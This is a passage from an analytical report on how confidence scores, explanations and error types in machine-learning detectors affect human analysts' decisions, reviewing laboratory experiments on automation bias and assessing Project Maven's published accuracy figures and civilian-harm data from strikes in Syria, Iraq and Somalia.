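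The Air Force team compared an ordinary classifier with a calibrated one. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues) each report on 130 online volunteers, probably the same ones. In each of ten rounds, volunteers had 15 seconds to check the labels on 15 pictures of cats and dogs. About three of the labels were wrong. A green border meant at least 80% confidence and a yellow one meant less. The ordinary classifier reported high confidence whether or not its label was right.

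According to Meyers and colleagues, people using the calibrated classifier performed better and decided faster. In written comments, these users mentioned more than four times as often that the classifier was accurate when its confidence was high.

The experiment suggests that people do better when a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy. But participants saw only cats and dogs, which both classifiers had learned, so the experiment doesn't test what happens with an unfamiliar object. It also had no group without borders, so the ordinary classifier's misleading green borders may account for some of the difference.

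In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues included animals the classifier had never learned, such as squirrels. Their 130 volunteers had 18 seconds to check each set of 15 pictures, five of which had wrong labels. A yellow border marked every mistake. One group saw mistakes only on cats and dogs, while the other saw them only on the unfamiliar animals.

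| | Mistakes on cats and dogs | Mistakes on unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of five | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Seconds per correction | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Rated understanding of how the system worked (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |

People understood the warnings better when the warnings appeared on unfamiliar animals, but they corrected slightly fewer mistakes. Harris and colleagues suggest that this group became complacent, but add that the difference was small and could be due to chance. Both groups used a calibrated classifier, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings helped. Some people checked every picture anyway, and one of them said this defeated the purpose of the algorithm.

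Neither experiment compared an ordinary classifier with a calibrated one on unfamiliar objects, the comparison that matters most for the launcher. Training models to lower their confidence on such objects is still the best-supported remedy. The team's other experiments found that people performed worst with classifiers that were often wrong but highly confident.

### Confident mistakes and convincing explanations

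In a 2026 experiment (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to advice with misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. People answered each one, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles.

On eight puzzles, right advice was labeled high confidence and wrong advice was labeled low confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points. On seven others, the researchers reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by only two points. People usually rejected right advice when it was labeled low confidence, and they were more likely to give up a right answer when the wrong advice was labeled high confidence.

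The biased figures in Sandia's visual search experiment may still have ranked cases correctly, but these reversed labels ranked right advice below wrong advice. The ranking would also be wrong if the rocket launcher scored higher than a real truck in shadow.

The size of the gap is less certain because the appropriate and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order. All the advice also had a label, so the 20-point gap does not measure the gain from adding good confidence information to advice.

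Even accurate scores may mislead people who misjudge probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting calibrated scores with prospect theory, which holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. An adjusted score might lead to better decisions, but an analyst could no longer read a score of 80% as an 80% chance that the detection is correct.

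An explanation can make a confident mistake more convincing. For the launcher, the software might display three trucks with similar wheels, highlight the vehicle's body on a heat map, and list its length and its position beside a road. These details would all be accurate but would support the wrong label. The software would not flag the launch tubes as a reason for doubt, because the model never learned what they indicate.

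Fregosi and colleagues describe a "white-box paradox", in which an explanation persuades people that wrong advice is reliable. They also describe the reverse, in which people reject correct advice because its explanation is incoherent.

In the bird-labelling experiment, people caught fewer wrong labels when they saw similar-looking training pictures, and more when boxes linked the matching parts. This is some evidence that such pictures can mislead people, and making mismatches easy to see seems the most promising remedy, although it also led people to reject more correct labels.

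### Objects the software missed

Confidence figures and explanations give an analyst no warning of an object the software missed.

Researchers at Sandia studied this problem for nuclear safeguards, the inspections meant to detect diverted nuclear material and undeclared facilities. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has expressed interest in using deep learning to help review surveillance data. Most of Sandia's experiments used a simpler task, finding a perfect letter T among similar shapes.

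Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, report five of these experiments. In the first, 37 people worked without software and found 74% of the Ts. In the others, a box marked the letter that simulated software had chosen, with no confidence figure. The second experiment had 208 participants and varied the software's accuracy. These are some of the results:

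| Software's accuracy | False alarms caught | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

People could catch a false alarm by looking at the letter in the box, but they had to search the whole image for a missed T. They found a smaller share of the missed Ts than unaided people found of all Ts. Different people took part in the two experiments, but for the second the researchers recruited only workers with a strong record, who should have had an advantage.

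An earlier Sandia experiment did not find this harm. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) report that people found 75% of the targets the software missed, about the same share as they found without help. The software was often wrong, which may have kept people searching.

The boxes can still raise the total number of targets people find. Suppose 100 images each contain a target and the software marks 90 of them. If people accept 99% of the correct boxes and find 52% of the targets the software missed, they will find about 94 targets, compared with 74 unaided. But in real imagery, the targets the software misses may include ones somebody tried to hide, such as a truck under a net.

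In the last two experiments, Matzen and colleagues tested whether different instructions would help. They told one group to categorise all images correctly, and gave other groups a more specific priority or a warning. The table averages the results for software that was 70%, 80% and 90% accurate:

| Instruction | False alarms caught | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Categorise all images correctly | 43% | 26% |
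| Images with a target matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a target matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Look out for any software error | 59% | 37% |
| Look out for false alarms | 47% | 29% |
| Look out for missed targets | 43% | 31% |

Warning people specifically about missed targets did little to help them find them. They did better when the researchers told them that images without a target mattered most, apparently because they then searched the images without boxes more carefully. A general warning to look out for errors also worked better than asking for accuracy.

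These percentages are much lower than in the second experiment, partly because the researchers no longer required workers to have a strong record. They excluded anyone who was less than 60% accurate, but the software was 70% accurate, so someone who accepted its every answer would have passed. The comparison between instructions is therefore more informative than the comparison with the 74% that people found unaided.

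The best-supported remedy for objects the detector misses is to make people responsible for confirming that an image is empty. An agency could ask analysts to sign off that they have searched each unmarked area, instead of only reminding them that the detector misses things. Even with the best instruction, people still found fewer than half of the targets the detector had missed.

### When false alarms do more harm

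An experiment with augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view, found the opposite pattern. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online volunteers to click on every tank in a series of simulated grassland scenes. Icons marked possible tanks, and their reliability ranged from 25% to 100%. The icons' errors were all unmarked tanks for one group and all houses marked as tanks for the other.

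The study found no single level of reliability that the icons had to reach before they helped. Icons that missed tanks never made people overlook more tanks than they did without icons, even at 25% reliability. Icons that gave false alarms made people overlook more tanks even when the icons were only slightly unreliable, and the harm was greater for distant tanks.

One group spent longer on each scene as the number of unmarked tanks rose, while the other spent less time as the number of marked houses rose, as if they had given up. Yet the two groups trusted the icons about equally, so people may not have realised how much the false alarms were affecting them.

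The comparison was not quite fair, because the group with false alarms had fewer tanks to find. At 25% reliability, this group saw nine tanks and 27 houses, all marked. The other group saw 36 tanks, nine of them marked. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, so the difference in the number of tanks could explain part of the result.

The results probably differ from Sandia's because different errors were hard to check in each task. In Sandia's task, people could easily read a T in a box, but finding one the system had missed took a long search. The tanks stood in the open, so people could often find them without an icon, but they might mistake a distant house with a tank icon for a tank. A scene could also contain up to eight tanks, so people who saw one without an icon would have reason to look for others.

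An imagery analyst could face either situation. It is hard to find a truck under a net without a box, or to rule out a blurry shed in drone video once the software has put a box around it. To avoid too many false alarms, Monfort and colleagues suggest limiting how far soldiers can raise a system's sensitivity. Where software is unreliable at long range, they also suggest marking only nearby objects and having soldiers concentrate on distant ones. They tested neither idea.

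### When the software has a good record

As software improves, checking its answers finds fewer errors. Someone who checks every answer will find an error in about three in 10 images if the software is 70% accurate, but in only one in 20 if it is 95% accurate. People who stop checking may not see any consequences for a long time.

Sandia's second experiment showed signs of this. People caught fewer false alarms when the software was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate, even though they only had to look inside the box to catch one. In one set of conditions in the third experiment, the software's only errors were false alarms. Five of about 30 people accepted all or nearly all of these false alarms when the software was 70% accurate, compared with 11 of about 30 when it was 90% accurate.

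The later experiments fit this pattern less closely. In the fifth, people caught more false alarms with the 90% software than with the 70% software, so a good record does not always make people careless.

Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even when it makes people less careful. At the rates in the second experiment, counting only simple misses and false alarms, people let through about four errors per 100 images with the 70% software and about two with the 90% software. They caught a smaller share of the 90% software's errors, but it made far fewer.

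Overestimating the software may be a bigger problem. Among people who used the software that was 50% accurate, those who guessed its accuracy correctly were right on 85% of the images it got wrong, compared with 67% for those who overestimated it. This is a reason to give people accurate reliability information, but it doesn't prove that doing so would help, because less careful people may both overlook errors and conclude that the software makes few.

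More visible mistakes might also keep people alert. In the third experiment, people using the 90% software caught 89% of false alarms when these made up two-thirds of its errors, but 50% when they made up one-third. They also found more of the missed targets when false alarms made up the larger share, 44% compared with 26%, though that difference was not statistically significant. An agency could try to produce the same effect by inserting known errors into analysts' work, but the experiment did not test that. The general warning to look out for errors has more direct support.

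### When people know too little to check

People also rely more on software when they can't judge its answers themselves. In a Sandia task that Matzen describes, people looked for cooling towers in images with help from software that was right 80% of the time. The software's wrong answers did not reduce the experts' accuracy, but novices were more likely to accept them.

People's knowledge of AI may matter, as well as their knowledge of the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare features such as the wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

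The experiment tested advice, not a confidence display. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that some advisers had had "extensive testing and training" and that others were still in training. They call these high-confidence and low-confidence advice, but the descriptions were only a rough guide to reliability and were unrelated to the particular aircraft. When the advice came from AI, the high-confidence description made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer.

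The researchers also measured people's background in AI. The table shows their estimates of how often people changed their answer after AI advice:

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures do not fully support Horowitz and Kahn's conclusion that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. Changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and the figures combine right and wrong advice. The results for the highest levels of AI knowledge are also based on few people, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

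The participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Accepting advice is reasonable for someone who is guessing. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of their changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated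 rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The two groups seemed equally likely to reject right advice, at about 45% of the same rounds. But judging by the counts, that is around nine in ten of the rounds with right advice, so the figure probably includes people who agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change.

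Training is the most commonly suggested remedy in this research. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend it along with better design and procedures. The cadets had received some instruction in AI and military decision-making, and their results are consistent with a benefit. But West Point also selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the public, so selection or timing could also explain the results. The cadets' greater background in AI doesn't clearly explain their advantage, because background did not predict mistakes after the analysis accounted for whether people were cadets or members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

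## Do the findings hold for working analysts and real operations?

The experiments are a better guide to how analysts will react to a confidence figure than to how much it will help them. Analysts have options that most participants didn't, such as asking for another image. But analysts often never learn whether they were right, while many participants found out after every trial. Few studies have tested working analysts, and the published accounts of strikes linked to Project Maven contain no details of any confidence information the operators saw.

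### How the job differs

Expertise probably reduces both the benefit and the harm of a confidence figure. In the earlier calculation with advice that was 90% or 60% right, even perfect use of the figure added very little for someone who was already highly accurate without the advice. In Sandia's cooling-tower task, the software's wrong answers misled novices more than experts. But an expert on trucks may be close to a novice at recognizing a new rocket launcher.

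Confidence figures could be more useful to analysts with access to other sources than they were in the laboratory. Most participants had to accept or reject advice on the spot, so a figure that stayed above 50% gave them little reason to change their decision. An analyst can also check a detection against another source, and could use the confidence figures to choose which detections to check. Suppose 50 detections each have a 90% chance of being right, another 50 each have a 60% chance, and the analyst can get a second image for 20 of them. If a second image always shows whether a detection is right, then on average checking 20 at random will catch five errors, while checking 20 from the less certain group will catch eight.

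The second source has to be independent of the first. Suppose a detection has a 60% chance of being right, and a separate report is four times as likely to exist if the truck is there as if it isn't. The report raises the chance to about 86%. If the report came from the same detector, the chance is still 60%. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) warns that one model's output can become another's input, and that a biased model can influence what data an agency collects next. The model may then become more confident because the new data shares its bias.

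Colleagues can help in a similar way. People in one Sandia experiment found 52% of the targets that 90% accurate software had missed. Two people searching independently at that rate would together find 77%. The gain would be smaller if the second person saw that the first had already approved the image. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) analyses cases in which a person's trust in an AI depended partly on how other people interacted with it, an effect that experiments on people working alone can't detect.

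Lack of feedback could make a confidence figure either more valuable or more dangerous. The students who steered simulated ships could learn from their results that the software was worse on hard problems, so they learned little more from the figures. An analyst who gets no results may have no other way to learn this, but also can't tell when the figures have stopped being accurate. Suppose an analyst learns the truth about one detection in 50. It would take 1,250 detections scored at 0.8 to get 25 known answers, and the resulting estimate of the detector's accuracy would still have a standard error of eight percentage points.

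Analysts also have to justify their conclusions to others. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) argues that a system should let users inspect and verify its goals and constraints as well as explain its outputs. An explanation could therefore help even if it doesn't make the first decision more accurate, because a supervisor could use it to find a mistake later. Most of the experiments on explanations scored only the first decision.

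Experiments also usually give each participant a fixed number of cases, while a military unit can use any time it saves to review more. If a display cuts wrong acceptances from five per 100 detections to three, but the unit now reviews 200 detections instead of 100, the total number of wrong acceptances rises from five to six.

### What practitioners ask for

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has published two reports on how intelligence analysts might use machine learning. Knack, Carter and Babuta wrote the first, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, in 2022 after consulting people in the field. According to a summary by UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, they recommended tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise, because a data scientist needs a different explanation than an analyst or an oversight body does.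 They also wanted analysts to help test models and interfaces, and noted that explanations tended to focus on mathematics.

Hughes and colleagues wrote the second report for GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional election threat, using made-up results from a plausible classification system.

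The officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results from models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm those results. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. This is mildly encouraging for object detection, which identifies what is present, but the exercise did not involve imagery.

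The officials disagreed about how much detail they needed. A few asked about the system's past use, testing and training. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the main report readable for everyone and offering technical details on request. They also recommend training, short expert briefings and formal accreditation of AI systems.

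These recommendations may be sensible, but the exercise tested what made officials more comfortable with AI results, not whether those measures helped them tell right results from wrong ones. An accreditation certificate could make an official more willing to accept both. One participant in the wider study warned that details about a particular tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and neglect other sources. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

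The report covers strategic decisions by senior officials and explicitly excludes operational and tactical ones. An official with a day to consider an election threat can ask for a briefing, but an analyst reviewing detections during an operation usually can't.

### What improved professionals' accuracy

Experiments by Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency provide stronger evidence because they measured performance as well as opinions. In the second of two sets of studies reported in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI's recommendations were more explainable. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose.

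The professionals said they relied more on the more explainable recommendations, but their decisions showed they did not. In many of the student experiments, by contrast, detailed displays improved accuracy mainly because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. If Hood's professionals became more accurate without relying more on the AI, they may have become better at judging which advice to accept or put more effort into the task. Hood found that people who could choose were more engaged, which fits the second possibility.

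The benefit of choice conflicts with the results of Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, whose student participants were no more accurate when they could choose between a simple and a detailed display. Professionals may resent having a display imposed on them more than students do. Hood found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms, and that choice reduced professionals' dislike of the AI.

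In Hood's other studies, people who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations when the format changed each time. Their answers to a later survey suggested that this was a conscious choice. A software update that rearranges the screen might therefore make inexperienced analysts less critical for a while. Hood recommends standard interfaces. Agencies could fix the layout and still let analysts decide how much detail to open.

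Preferences alone are a weaker guide, since people in several of the earlier experiments preferred or trusted displays that didn't help them most.

### What "confidence" means in an intelligence report

A detector's confidence is different from an intelligence agency's "high confidence" in a judgement. US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analytic reports, distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Analytic confidence is how firmly the evidence and reasoning support the judgement, and it depends partly on the quality and quantity of the sources.

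At the depot, all three might look like this:

| Statement | What it describes | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Truck, 0.83" | The detector's estimate for one box | A clearer image or a different model |
| "The unit will very likely leave before dawn" | The chance of an event, here 80% to 95% | News about the unit's plans |
| "We have low confidence in this judgement" | The strength of the evidence and reasoning | More or better sources, even if the likelihood stays the same |

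Likelihood and confidence can vary independently. An analyst with excellent sources might have high confidence that there is an even chance of the unit leaving. Another analyst, with only one blurred image, might think departure very likely but have low confidence in that judgement. To avoid confusion, the directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

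Even a perfectly calibrated score is only a starting point for a likelihood. Suppose an analyst wants to report that all five boxes scoring above 0.7 contain trucks. If their errors are independent, the chance is

0.96 × 0.91 × 0.88 × 0.83 × 0.71 ≈ 0.45

which the directive would call a "roughly even chance", although each box on its own is probably a truck. One of the five is in fact the container.

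A model's confidence in a detection is easy to confuse with an analyst's confidence in the evidence because both are described in the same words. Palantir's data format allows a detection to be labeled HIGH. Someone who copied that into a report as "high confidence" would turn a model's estimate for one detection into a claim about the strength of all the evidence.

UK analysts make a similar distinction. They use the Probability Yardstick, a set of standard phrases for likelihood, and an Analytical Confidence Rating for the evidence behind a judgement. Hughes and colleagues propose a way to feed a model's performance into both:

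1. Analysts receive the model's error rates at different thresholds, along with information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. They reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. They combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating, which helps them choose the likelihood phrase and write the confidence statement.

This would spare a minister from interpreting error rates. But the two measures in the second step describe the model as a whole, so they resemble reliability information more than a confidence figure. The final rating could fail to reflect that the model gave box A a much higher confidence score than box J. The analyst would have to use that information earlier, when deciding which boxes to count.

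Participants generally thought that most final reports would need to disclose only that AI had been used. The NGA has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A commander can't judge from such a notice alone how likely the result is to be right.

### Published accuracy figures

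Few figures for Maven's accuracy in real operations are public, and those are hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept, reports from Katrina Manson's book that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10% accurate. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems.

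These figures come without a definition of accuracy. A figure of 30% could mean that 30% of the software's boxes are correct, so analysts have to reject the other 70%, or that the software finds 30% of the vehicles, so analysts have to search for the rest. At the depot, with a threshold of 0.3, the detector would score 70% on the first measure and 88% on the second.

If most boxes are wrong, good confidence figures could be very useful, as they were for the pilots who used the icing software. But unfamiliar terrain is also where calibration is most likely to fail.

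Officials have published more about speed. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Whitworth said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a team of 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a team of 20 made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than participants had in most of the experiments, but a real decision may involve far more than checking a label. Neither claim includes the number of correct decisions.

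### The strikes near Barisha and in Iraq

The 2019 strike near Barisha, in Syria, shows how a correct detection can contribute to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when a vehicle passed about 300 metres away. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

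A farm labourer named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that friends had been driving him home from work when helicopters attacked them. The attack blew off his right arm, partly disabled his left hand, and killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

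Shabibi takes the detection from Manson's book and the survivor's account from NPR. If both describe the same vehicle, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But a high confidence figure for "vehicle" would not have shown whether the people inside were a threat, which was the question that mattered, and it could have misled anyone who read it as confidence that the vehicle was hostile. This failure is only a possibility, because Shabibi does not say whether operators saw a confidence figure or an explanation. The strike therefore isn't evidence for or against either.

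A later case shows how hard it can be to establish that software played any part. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said computer vision had helped identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

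When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had been used at any point in targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the military can't tell whether AI helped select a target, it probably can't tell which score appeared on the screen or whether anyone read it.

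### Civilian harm in Somalia

The November 2026 analysis by Airwars and The Intercept asked what happened to civilian harm after Maven arrived in Somalia. Manson dates its arrival there to December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives these counts for the two years before and after, to which the deaths per strike have been added:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
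| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the rise in the number of strikes. If the death rate had stayed at 0.39 civilians per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

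The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so chance could explain the change. The counts also depend on what Airwars could document.

Maven could have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets, but US policy also changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and ground raids, according to The War Horse, a military news organisation. The order reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

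The "before" period therefore includes more than eight months under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't separate Maven's effect from the policy's. Later figures also suggest that policy mattered a great deal. According to Task & Purpose, another military news outlet, Airwars counted 219 US strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term but 51 during Joe Biden's four years in office, when Maven was spreading through the US military.

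Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a weaker claim than saying AI increased the harm. The Intercept's article mentions the other causes, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Official figures don't settle the question either. In 2019, US Africa Command said 110 strikes had killed 800 terrorists. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) it was implausible that none of the dead were civilians. Experts cited by The Intercept (2020) said looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. The command said at the time that it was assessing allegations from Airwars and reviewing some of its earlier findings. Responding to the 2026 analysis, Palantir said Maven's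 technology was critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, but the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's summary included no accuracy figures.
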